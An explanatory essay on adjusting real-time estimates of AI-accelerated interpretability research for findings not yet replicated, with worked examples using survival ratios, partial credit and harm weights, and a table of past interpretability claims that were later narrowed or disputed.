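# Correcting real-time estimates of AI research speedup for findings not yet replicated

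## What is counted, and why the count arrives before the evidence

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. AI tools now do a growing part of this research, and one natural way to measure the speedup is to compare the number of results this quarter with the number in a comparable quarter before the tools arrived. The count is available almost immediately, but finding out which results are correct takes longer because somebody else has to test them, and some are never tested. A speedup estimate made today therefore includes untested results along with those that have passed a test.

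Counting findings before they are replicated can affect safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour among the field's goals, and a developer who believes that such work is speeding up may plan around that belief.

### Circuits, patching and features

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but not the mechanisms that training produces, which they mostly do not understand. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for reverse engineering a network: breaking it into parts, hypothesizing what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. If the test fails, the researcher returns to one of the earlier steps.

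A language model given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Two kinds of component do most of the computation in such a model. Attention heads carry information from one word position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. A circuit is a subset of these components that together performs a task. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this circuit with 18 attention heads in six groups. One group is called the "name movers", and the claim is that its heads copy the missing name to the end of the sentence.

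Activation patching is the usual way to test a claim like that. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and then on an altered one, for example with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then runs the original sentence again, but replaces one head's output with its value from the altered run and lets the rest of the model compute as normal. If the model now predicts "John", the head was carrying information about which name belongs at the end. If nothing changes, the head probably does not matter for this pair of sentences, though another component may be compensating for the loss, which is one reason a single patching result is weak evidence.

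Heads and neurons are awkward units because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to re-express the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries are called "features", and researchers hope that each stands for one concept. The best-known example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers held it at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in answers on other subjects. The method has extracted millions of features from that model, but Barez cautions in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that not all of them are interpretable.

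### The part that AI now does

Millions of features are too many for people to label by hand, so labelling was an early use of AI. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write plain-language explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. In this kind of work, a person decides which experiments to run, and the language model names the pattern in the text that activates a neuron or feature.

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built goes further and illustrates the workflow well. A human researcher chooses a task and supplies the circuit, the list of components that earlier work identified. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, then studies the components one at a time. In each round it reviews the results of previous experiments, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments with a reason for each. It can patch activations,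 look up which words a head attends to, translate an intermediate state of the model into words (the "logit lens"), and write its own test sentences, for instance by replacing "gave" with another verb. The loop ends when the agent submits a final description and requests no more experiments. The same model then groups components with similar descriptions.

The agent took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. The six circuits in the study have 143 components, so one pass produces 143 descriptions, each with a summary of the evidence for it. Human circuit analysis has typically required several researchers and a lot of time. The agent's descriptions often, though not consistently, matched the published human ones, but a count of output includes all 143 whether or not they match.

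Agents have also carried out studies from start to finish, although the clearest case is outside interpretability. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety study that nine Claude agents ran over 800 cumulative hours. The study's results could be scored immediately, unlike most claims about a model's internals. Explanations of internals are open-ended, can vary a lot from run to run, and often have no known right answer to check them against.

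### Findings and their tests

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely, so counting failures requires fixed definitions. A *finding* is one stated claim about how a model works internally, with the evidence offered for it. A paper may contain one finding or dozens. *Reproduction* means rerunning the original analysis, with the same code and data or a rebuilt version, to check whether it gives the reported result. *Replication* means independently testing the same claim with new data, models or methods. A *reversal* is a later result that shows a finding to be false or much narrower than claimed.

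AI systems have become good at reproducing published results. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic uses the word "replicate" for this, but the test collects no new data. If the original researchers drew a wrong conclusion from badly chosen example sentences, every rerun will reproduce it.

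Replication looks more like what happened to attention head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small open model. In 2024 Tigges and colleagues described it as a previous-token head, one that attends mainly to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. In 2026 Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that the preceding token drew the most attention in only 42% of cases. They question the label but go no further. The head does behave as described a good part of the time, so anyone keeping a tally will have to decide how much narrower a claim must become before it counts as reversed, and write that decision down.

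Most new findings have been neither replicated nor reversed. A finding from last month lacks a replication mainly because other researchers have not had time to test it, so the lack is very little evidence of whether the finding is true. Striking all untested findings from the count, or leaving them all in, would treat a missing test as a test result.

Suppose a laboratory has published *n* findings, of which *h* have held up under replication and *r* have been reversed. If the tests are sound, the share that would hold up if all were adequately tested lies between *h*/*n* (every untested finding is false) and (*n* − *r*)/*n* (every untested finding is true). The width of that range is the untested share. In an invented example with 40 findings, of which three held up, one was reversed and 36 are untested, the true share could be anything from 7.5% to 97.5%. The 75% success rate among the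 four tested findings is an unreliable estimate of the true share, because four is a tiny sample and researchers tend to test claims that are famous or look suspicious, so the four are unlikely to be typical. Narrowing the range takes more tests or outside information about how often findings of this kind hold up.

### What the laboratories publish

Laboratories already publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. None of the prominent laboratories reports interpretability separately in its headline figures or states a deduction for results that later fail.

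The most relevant measure is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way to track how far AI is building its own next version, and also gives figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

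IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them the finest task categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. For August, it rated 26% of the work at AL4, up from under 1% in February, with more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such figures and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

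Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures a division of labour. The share of work at AL4 can rise while the number of findings stays flat, and a task gets the same level whether or not its product later holds up. Some of the 378 categories may well cover interpretability, but the press accounts give only company-wide shares. The compute data cover safety research separately. It used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the part that AI itself drove. But compute is an input, so it doesn't measure findings either. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic also calls it an imperfect gauge of attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power.

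METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured something closer to a speedup. Its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic for about eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR also warned that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A claim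 about what an attention head does is much harder to assess than a benchmark answer, which is graded within minutes, and the 1.9 figure does not measure whether researchers are producing such claims faster or whether the claims hold up better.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Twelve and 1.9 measure different things, so the gap between them is not an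 error rate, but it does suggest that people's sense of how much they are getting done is a poor guide to how much progress results. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Weeks against years

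All these figures come out quickly. Anthropic's compute sample ended on 20 July and the numbers were public on 17 September. METR finished its work at the company on 29 October and published a week later. By contrast, more than a year passed before anyone tested the label on head 2.6, and the test happened almost by accident. An agent's experiments on the same circuit failed to show the expected pattern, and the researchers looked into why. If they had picked a different circuit, the label might still be untested.

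Publishing more findings does not automatically lead to more testing. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* describes a version of this problem in software at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. A queue of unreviewed code is visible and delays the code behind it. But researchers can publish, cite and count a finding that no one has replicated, so the backlog of untested findings grows without slowing anyone down. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a field publishes 100 findings a year and tests 20 of them. If AI raises publication to 300 and testing to 30, the tested share falls from 20% to 10% even though more findings are tested.

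AI can largely handle reproduction, if CORE-Bench is a fair guide. Replication is harder to automate because somebody has to decide what new data or method could show the claim to be wrong. If the same model proposes the finding and designs the test, it may miss the same errors both times. Automated replication would greatly shorten the delay if it worked, but it would need checking against slower tests before anyone could rely on it.

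Until then, the delay distorts comparisons between periods. Call all the findings published in one period a cohort. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter three years ago produced 100 findings, last quarter produced 300, and 30% of each cohort is wrong. The true ratio of sound findings is 210 to 70, or 3. Other researchers have reported 20 reversals in the old cohort over three years, and three in the new one over a few weeks. Subtracting every known reversal leaves 297 against 80, a ratio of about 3.7, which makes the speedup look larger than it is. In this example, leaving the failures in would have given the right answer, since 300 to 100 is also a ratio of 3.

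## From an output count to a corrected speedup

A speedup estimate should compare the number of sound findings in two periods. That number is the count of published findings times the survival rate, the share that would hold up under adequate testing. For two periods of equal length,

corrected speedup = (new findings × new survival rate) ÷ (baseline findings × baseline survival rate).

New findings divided by baseline findings is the raw speedup, so this becomes

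corrected speedup = raw speedup × (new survival rate ÷ baseline survival rate).

The fraction in brackets is the survival ratio. If the laboratory hired people between the two periods, both counts should be per researcher, or the raw speedup will partly measure hiring.

The correction depends only on the ratio of the two survival rates, so equal failure rates cancel, as in the earlier example where 30% of both cohorts was wrong. Even if nine findings in ten were false in both periods, a raw speedup of 3 would still be 3 after correction. If most interpretability findings are wrong, that may be a good reason to think less of the field's output, but it is not by itself a reason to lower a speedup estimate. Lowering the estimate requires an argument that AI-assisted findings fail more often than the older ones did. They might also fail less often, for instance if researchers use cheap AI labour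 to check their claims before publishing, in which case the corrected speedup is higher than the raw one.

The size of the output does not show which of these happens. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes FARS, an automated research system that produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics in a public deployment, but that count is compatible with almost any survival rate.

### A worked example

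Suppose a team published 20 findings in a quarter before it had AI tools. Other researchers have since tested all 20, and 12 held up, a survival rate of 60%. Last quarter, a team of the same size published 60 findings with AI assistance, and nobody has tested them yet. The raw speedup is 60 ÷ 20 = 3.

Comparing the 12 old findings that survived testing with all 60 new ones gives a speedup of 5, which is wrong because the new findings have not been tested. The comparison assumes that all of them will survive. This error produces an apparent speedup even when nothing has changed. If a team published 20 findings in each quarter and 12 of the old ones survived, it would seem to have sped up by a factor of 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.7. In general, the error multiplies the raw speedup by one over the baseline survival rate, so it is larger in fields where fewer findings survive. With a baseline survival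 rate of 30%, a team whose output had not changed would seem to have sped up by a factor of 3.3.

If 40% of the new findings hold up, 24 are sound, and the corrected speedup is 24 ÷ 12 = 2. The table varies only that rate.

| Survival rate of the 60 new findings (invented) | Sound new findings | Survival ratio | Corrected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 12 | 0.33 | 1 |
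| 30% | 18 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 24 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 50% | 30 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 48 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 100% | 60 | 1.67 | 5 |

The speedup disappears when the new survival rate falls to the baseline rate divided by the raw speedup, here 60% ÷ 3 = 20%. Below that rate, the team learns less than it did before, despite publishing three times as much. Calculating the break-even rate doesn't require an estimate of the new survival rate, so someone who doubts the speedup can simply ask whether a survival rate as low as 20% is plausible for this kind of work.

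Testing a small sample of the new findings gives only an imprecise correction. If the team picks ten of the 60 at random and four hold up, the best estimate of the share that hold up is 40%, but a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 69%. The corrected speedup could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.4, so the team can't tell whether there was a speedup at all. Most teams will have to combine such tests with outside evidence. They can use the record of past reversals to estimate the baseline rate, and the checks made so far on AI-produced work to estimate the new rate.

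### Conditions for comparing the cohorts

Epidemiologists worked out a correction of the same form decades ago. They estimate how much more often a disease occurs in people exposed to a risk than in others, but their registries list some people as ill who are not. Green (1983), in *Use of predictive value to adjust relative risk estimates*, derived formulas that adjust the comparison using the predictive value, which is the share of recorded cases that are real. The survival rate is the equivalent share for findings. Brenner and Gefeller (1993), in *Use of the Positive Predictive Value to Correct for Disease Misclassification*, developed a correction that requires checking only samples of the people listed as ill. For research, this means that it is enough to test samples of published findings, without searching for true claims that researchers missed or never wrote up.

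Brenner and Gefeller's method requires the registry to catch the same share of real cases in both groups. Applied to findings, it requires the same share of sound results to be published in both periods, and AI may well break this condition. Suppose researchers used to leave half of their sound results unpublished because writing them up took too long, and a language model now writes up everything. The number of sound published findings doubles even though researchers discover no more than before. This speedup in publishing has some value, but it isn't a speedup in discovery.

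A laboratory's survival rate can fall even if its standard of evidence stays the same. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, use a simple model in which the share of false findings depends on the strictness of the test, its power to detect real effects, and the share of hypotheses that are true. Suppose a test accepts 5% of false hypotheses and 80% of true ones, and is applied to 1,000 hypotheses. If 300 of them are true, the test yields 240 true findings and 35 false ones, a survival rate of 87%. If only 100 are true, it yields 80 true findings and 45 false ones, a survival rate of 64%. An agent that writes several hypotheses per round, as the circuit-studying agent described earlier does, could easily be working with a lower share of true ones than a person who tests only a favourite. With these invented figures, the survival ratio is 0.73, which reduces a raw speedup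 of 3 to 2.2.

Both cohorts also need the same definition of "held up". *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) judged the same replications by thirteen methods, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. If one judged the baseline cohort by the most lenient method and an equally good AI-assisted cohort by the strictest, a raw speedup of 3 would shrink to about 1.1. Swapping the methods would raise it to about 7.8. Using either method for both cohorts would give roughly the right answer, so consistency matters more here than finding the best definition. Inconsistent standards are a danger for interpretability because the old findings mostly faced whatever tests other researchers happened to run over several years, while the new ones are likely to face a quick automated check.

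### When to remove duplicates

Two entries that make the same claim about the same model should count once if the count is supposed to measure how much people have learned. A second entry that rests on new data or a different method is a replication and belongs in the evidence for the survival rate. If the same AI system produced both entries from the same data, the second is neither a new finding nor an independent test and should be removed.

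If AI-assisted and unassisted work contain equal shares of duplicates, the duplicates cancel out of the speedup estimate, just as equal failure rates do. But there is reason to expect a larger share in AI-assisted work, where many copies of one model may be looking at the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews studies of generative AI's early effects on research output. Researchers whose papers show signs of AI use post 36% to 60% more preprints a month, depending on the server. In a study of 41 million papers, AI use was associated with more output and more citations, but also with narrower topics and less follow-on engagement. These findings make it risky to assume that duplicates cancel, but they don't establish how much to subtract, because they are associations across all of science and narrower topics are not the same as duplicates.

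In the worked example, suppose 9 of the 24 sound new findings repeat other sound findings on the list and the baseline has no repeats. Fifteen distinct sound findings remain, so the corrected speedup falls from 2 to 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25. The count should also exclude new findings that repeat those already in the baseline cohort.

In interpretability, a mismatch in what counts as one finding can inflate the raw speedup, and it is easy to overlook. A human paper on the Mary-and-John circuit might present six findings, one per group of attention heads, while an agent that studies one head at a time writes 18 descriptions. Comparing the 18 descriptions with the six groups gives a raw speedup of 3 from the choice of unit alone. The unit also changes the survival rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 55.1% of 274 claims replicated, but the rate was 49.3% when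 counted by paper (164 papers). Either unit can work if it is used for both the count and the survival rate in both periods.

### Findings that are partly right

The calculation so far counts each finding as either sound or worthless, but many are in between. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, cite estimates that about 64% of psychology studies replicate, with effects about 68% as large as originally reported. An all-or-nothing score gives full credit to an effect that is a third smaller than reported.

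The fix is to give each finding a credit between 0 and 1 and use the average credit in place of the survival rate in the same formula. If four of the eight failed baseline findings turn out to be half right, the baseline cohort is worth 14 instead of 12. If nobody finds anything half right among the new cohort's failures, that cohort is still worth 24, and the corrected speedup drops from 2 to 1.7. It would be a mistake to give partial credit only to the new findings, which people remember better and may be more inclined to defend.

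How to choose the credit is less clear. The previous-token head in Pythia-160M attended most to the preceding token in 42% of the cases tested, but the claim doesn't necessarily deserve a credit of 0.42. The label may be mostly fine for someone who wants a rough map of the model, but useless to someone building a tool that relies on the head. Whoever assigns the credits should set the scale before seeing which cohort it favours.

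### Findings of unequal importance

A label for one feature out of millions and an explanation of how a model detects that it is being tested each count as one finding. The obvious remedy is to weight findings by their value. The total value of a cohort is then the number of findings, times their average weight, times the share of that weight that belongs to sound findings. Dividing the new cohort by the old one gives

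corrected speedup = raw speedup × ratio of average weights × weighted survival ratio.

The middle factor is new, and it is probably below 1 because AI makes small findings especially easy to produce. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, which do not rise and fall together. The review objects that the measures that rise with AI use are the easiest for academic evaluation to count, while the social value lies in the others.

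METR (2026) takes a useful approach to this from the economics of price indices. When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, so the measured uplift depends on whether one uses the mix of tasks from before or after the change. For example, an engineer might spend four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes, with each document or code change taking an hour. AI then halves the time per code change and does nothing for documents. The engineer's old day of four documents and four code changes now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer keeps splitting the time equally, the new day contains four documents and eight code changes, which would once have taken 12 hours, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures under simplifying assumptions, mainly that the engineer divides the time to get the most value from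 it.

The gap widens when AI helps more unevenly. In METR's second example, a code change used to take five hours and now takes one. The uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and it is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Anthropic gives a possible example. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a human four years. The fixes cut those errors by a factor of a thousand, so they had value, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

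Epoch AI looked at code changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three AI models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer working without AI. This is much better than counting lines, but the hours of human work saved on the tasks people now choose are METR's new-task measure, which tends to exceed the gain in value. Weighting each finding by the hours a human would have needed has the same bias, and would give a million feature labels an enormous weight. It would be better to weight each finding by what people would have given up to get it. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried something similar by asking about "value" separately from speed, where value means what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. The answers are subjective, but the question is probably about the right quantity.

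Citations cannot help with a real-time estimate, although they look like a more objective weight, because a finding from last month has hardly any. They may also favour findings that do not replicate. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports this pattern for top journals in psychology and economics and for general-interest journals. If it holds here, a citation-weighted survival rate is lower than the unweighted one. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports instead that citations do not predict replicability, so the direction of the bias is unsettled. The same paper reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles received five citations or fewer within three years, while 1.3% received more than 50. With weights this uneven, a handful of findings determines the total. A laboratory that can run only a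 few replications should therefore use many of them on the findings with the most weight, and account for that choice when it estimates the survival rate for the rest.

### Findings that do harm

A false finding can be worse than no finding, because other people build on it, and correction doesn't fully stop them. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cuts a paper's citations to less than half but does not end them. A failed replication seems to reduce citations less. Clark and colleagues estimate that they fall by 14% afterwards, while Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no change in the citation gap between papers that replicated and papers that failed, and found that only 12% of later citations mention the failure. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that false machine-generated claims also enter the literature that later AI systems learn from and search, but leaves measuring this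 to later work.

Miller and Ulrich account for harm by giving a true positive a payoff of 1 and letting a false positive have a negative payoff. With a payoff of −2, one false finding cancels the benefit of two true ones. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* recommends a composite measure of this kind over maximizing the replication rate alone. If each false finding does harm *h*, a cohort's net value is the number of sound findings minus *h* times the number of false ones. The table applies this formula to the worked example with a new survival rate of 40%.

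| Harm of a false finding (a sound one is worth 1; invented) | Baseline: 12 sound, 8 false | New: 24 sound, 36 false | Corrected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | −12 | none (net loss) |

A fairly modest harm turns a doubling into a slowdown. Equal survival rates would still cancel as long as the net value is positive, so harm affects the speedup only by magnifying a difference in survival. At a harm of 2, both cohorts in the example have negative net value, so their ratio is meaningless and it is better to report the two net values.

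No one knows the right value of *h*, and it surely differs between findings. A false claim does no harm if nobody reads it, but it might do a great deal if a developer uses it to decide whether a model is safe. If *h* is above about 0.43, the corrected estimate implies that the team in the example has slowed down.

### Why a discount on code works differently

The most careful public attempt to turn an output count into a research speedup is a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa of METR. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa asks how much more research the eightfold increase implies. His conclusions are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

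Kwa treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

*Y* = (code)^*β* × (everything else)^(1−*β*).

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics. If code rises by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor *U* = *M*^*β*. Kwa sets *β* at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and gets *U* = 8^0.5 = 2.83. The code from Anthropic's AI tools would then raise research output about as much as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

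Extra code may be of little use if other work is the bottleneck, so Kwa also uses a more general function that allows code and other work to be anything from poor to good substitutes. The estimated speedup stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across most plausible values for how well one substitutes for the other. If other work is a severe bottleneck, researchers will shift their time away from coding, and code output can only have grown eightfold if AI makes an hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. That frees a lot of time for the other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time on coding, and a much smaller gain per hour explains the same growth in output. The two effects balance almost exactly when output has grown about eightfold.

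The estimate is much less robust to *β*, which Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary. The formula gives 1.9 when *β* is 0.3 and 4.3 when *β* is 0.7.

Kwa then discounts the eightfold increase in code, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Kwa divides by the central estimate of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy", and this reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4. The simple formula now gives 4.4^0.5, or about 2.1. A version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code gives 1.84 to 2.08, down from 2.33 to 2.66 without the discount.

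So removing 45% of the code lowers the estimated research output by only 26%. The exponent shrinks the discount because code is an input that accounts for half of the work in this model, and padding in the code does not make the researcher's thinking worse. But a false finding wastes the code, thinking and writing that went into it, so a discount for false findings applies to the whole output and multiplies the speedup directly. With the survival ratio of two-thirds from the worked example, a speedup of 2.83 falls to 1.89. If the same discount of a third applied only to the code, the speedup would fall to 2.31.

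Kwa's best guess is that AI coding tools alone have sped up Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5 times. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, which the simple formula converts to a speedup of only 1.6. On verbosity, Kwa replies that code per person jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times the baseline in a single quarter, when most of the code was already AI-written, and that the newer models do not seem much wordier. That seems right about verbosity, but it does not help much with low-value code, which is likely to grow as code gets easier to produce. The model handles such code by assuming that researchers divide their time so as to produce the most research, which may not be true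 of people who enjoy building things with AI.

The verbosity discount does not apply to a count of interpretability findings, since padding in the code does not add findings. An estimate that starts from lines of code needs both corrections, first the discount on code inside the exponent and then the survival ratio on the result. With Kwa's figures and the invented survival ratio of two-thirds, an eightfold increase in code becomes a speedup of about 1.4. If a bug produced a false finding, the survival ratio already accounts for the damage, so discounting the buggy code as well would subtract it twice.

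## Which interpretability findings were reversed, and what failure rate they suggest

Correcting a speedup estimate requires a survival rate for the baseline cohort, which depends on how often older interpretability findings failed. The field's record of reversals provides a good deal of evidence about how findings fail and how long it takes, but much less about how often they fail.

### Nine claims that ran into trouble

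Several well-known claims failed because the evidence for them would have looked much the same whether or not they were true. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each word of its input. Researchers often read them as showing which words mattered to an answer, but this reading is still disputed. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could often produce the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year that a model would not naturally learn the alternative weights, and that whether attention weights explain an answer depends on what one wants from an explanation.

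Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022 to identify which statements a model represents as true. The method looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that many properties of a text other than its truth can satisfy this condition. For instance, if the prompts included a character's opinion, the method could detect that opinion instead of the truth.

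Facts inside a model turned out to be harder to locate than they first seemed. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then edited the weights there so that the model placed the tower in Rome, which seemed to confirm that they had found the right place. A year later, Hase and colleagues found that the patching results were a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. The editing technique still worked, but its success was no longer good evidence of where a fact is stored.

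Individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could also be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme, but that the theme changed when the sentences came from another dataset.

A newer version of patching replaces one direction within a component's activity instead of all of it. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a patch can change the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Developers of this kind of method replied in 2024 that the warning relied on a definition of "illusion" that would also include good explanations.

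The table adds four more claims. The delays are differences between years of publication, so each can be off by up to a year.

| Claim | Published | Test that challenged it | Reversal delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps show which pixels an image classifier relies on | 2014 | Randomizing the network's weights (2018) | 4 years | False for some methods, narrower for others |
| Attention weights show which words mattered | about 2015 | Finding other weights that give the same answer (2019) | about 4 years | Still disputed |
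| A BERT neuron stands for one concept | no single date | Using sentences from other datasets (2021) | unknown | Narrower |
| Patching shows which layer to edit to change a fact | 2022 | Editing other layers (2023) | 1 year | Reinterpreted |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model takes to be true | 2022 | Adding other properties that fit the condition (2023) | 1 year | Narrower |
| Patching one direction shows what the model uses | 2023 | Tracing the pathway that the patch activates (2023) | under 1 year | Still disputed |
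| A small network combines shuffles by multiplying matrices | 2023 | A rival analysis (2024), then a reconciliation (2025) | 1 year, then 1 more | Partly right |
| Sparse autoencoder features show what a model has learned | 2023 | Applying the method to random networks (2025) | 2 years | Narrower |
| Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is a previous-token head | 2024 | Running it on ordinary text (2026) | 2 years | Probably narrower |

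None of the nine claims was completely false. Most were partly right but overstated, so the record looks much worse under all-or-nothing scoring than with partial credit.

The delays are also less reassuring than they look because the recent rows can only contain short ones. A claim from 2023, for example, cannot yet have taken four years to fail.

### Explanations of random networks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. The simplest kind, from 2014, measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Later methods produced cleaner maps, and people judged them largely by whether the highlighted parts made sense, such as the outline of a bird when the classifier's answer was "bird".

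Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the layers nearest the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change a lot. Some maps, such as those from guided backpropagation, hardly changed. They mostly traced edges in the image, which don't depend on the network's weights. Plain gradient maps did change, so they passed the test.

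The methods that passed that test were still open to doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work in which small changes to an image altered the explanation, or researchers manipulated the explanation while the prediction stayed the same. A theoretical result from 2024 showed that no method of this family can have all the properties people intuitively want across broad classes of models. People still use saliency maps, but a map that looks plausible is no longer good evidence that the explanation is correct.

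The salmon in the title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis reported brain activity that predicted the emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model whose weights were all random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found several patterns of activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activity also predicted this better than chance.

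Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in 2025. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders in 2023 partly because their features were much easier to interpret than neurons. When Heap and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights, many of the resulting features also looked interpretable. A random network still preserves some of the structure of the text it receives, so a feature that activates on legal language may reflect the similar wording of legal texts and be only weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

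Other studies found that the features often fail to carry over to new settings or tasks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists another problem, called absorption, among the field's known pitfalls. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Someone who looked only at the words that activate the first feature would miss this.

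Some features still have experimental support. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model's answers changed in the expected way, and a random network could not have produced that result. But each feature that looks interpretable is a hypothesis that needs its own test. This makes findings hard to count, because a single result from 2025 weakened the evidence for a very large number of feature labels without showing which of them are wrong.

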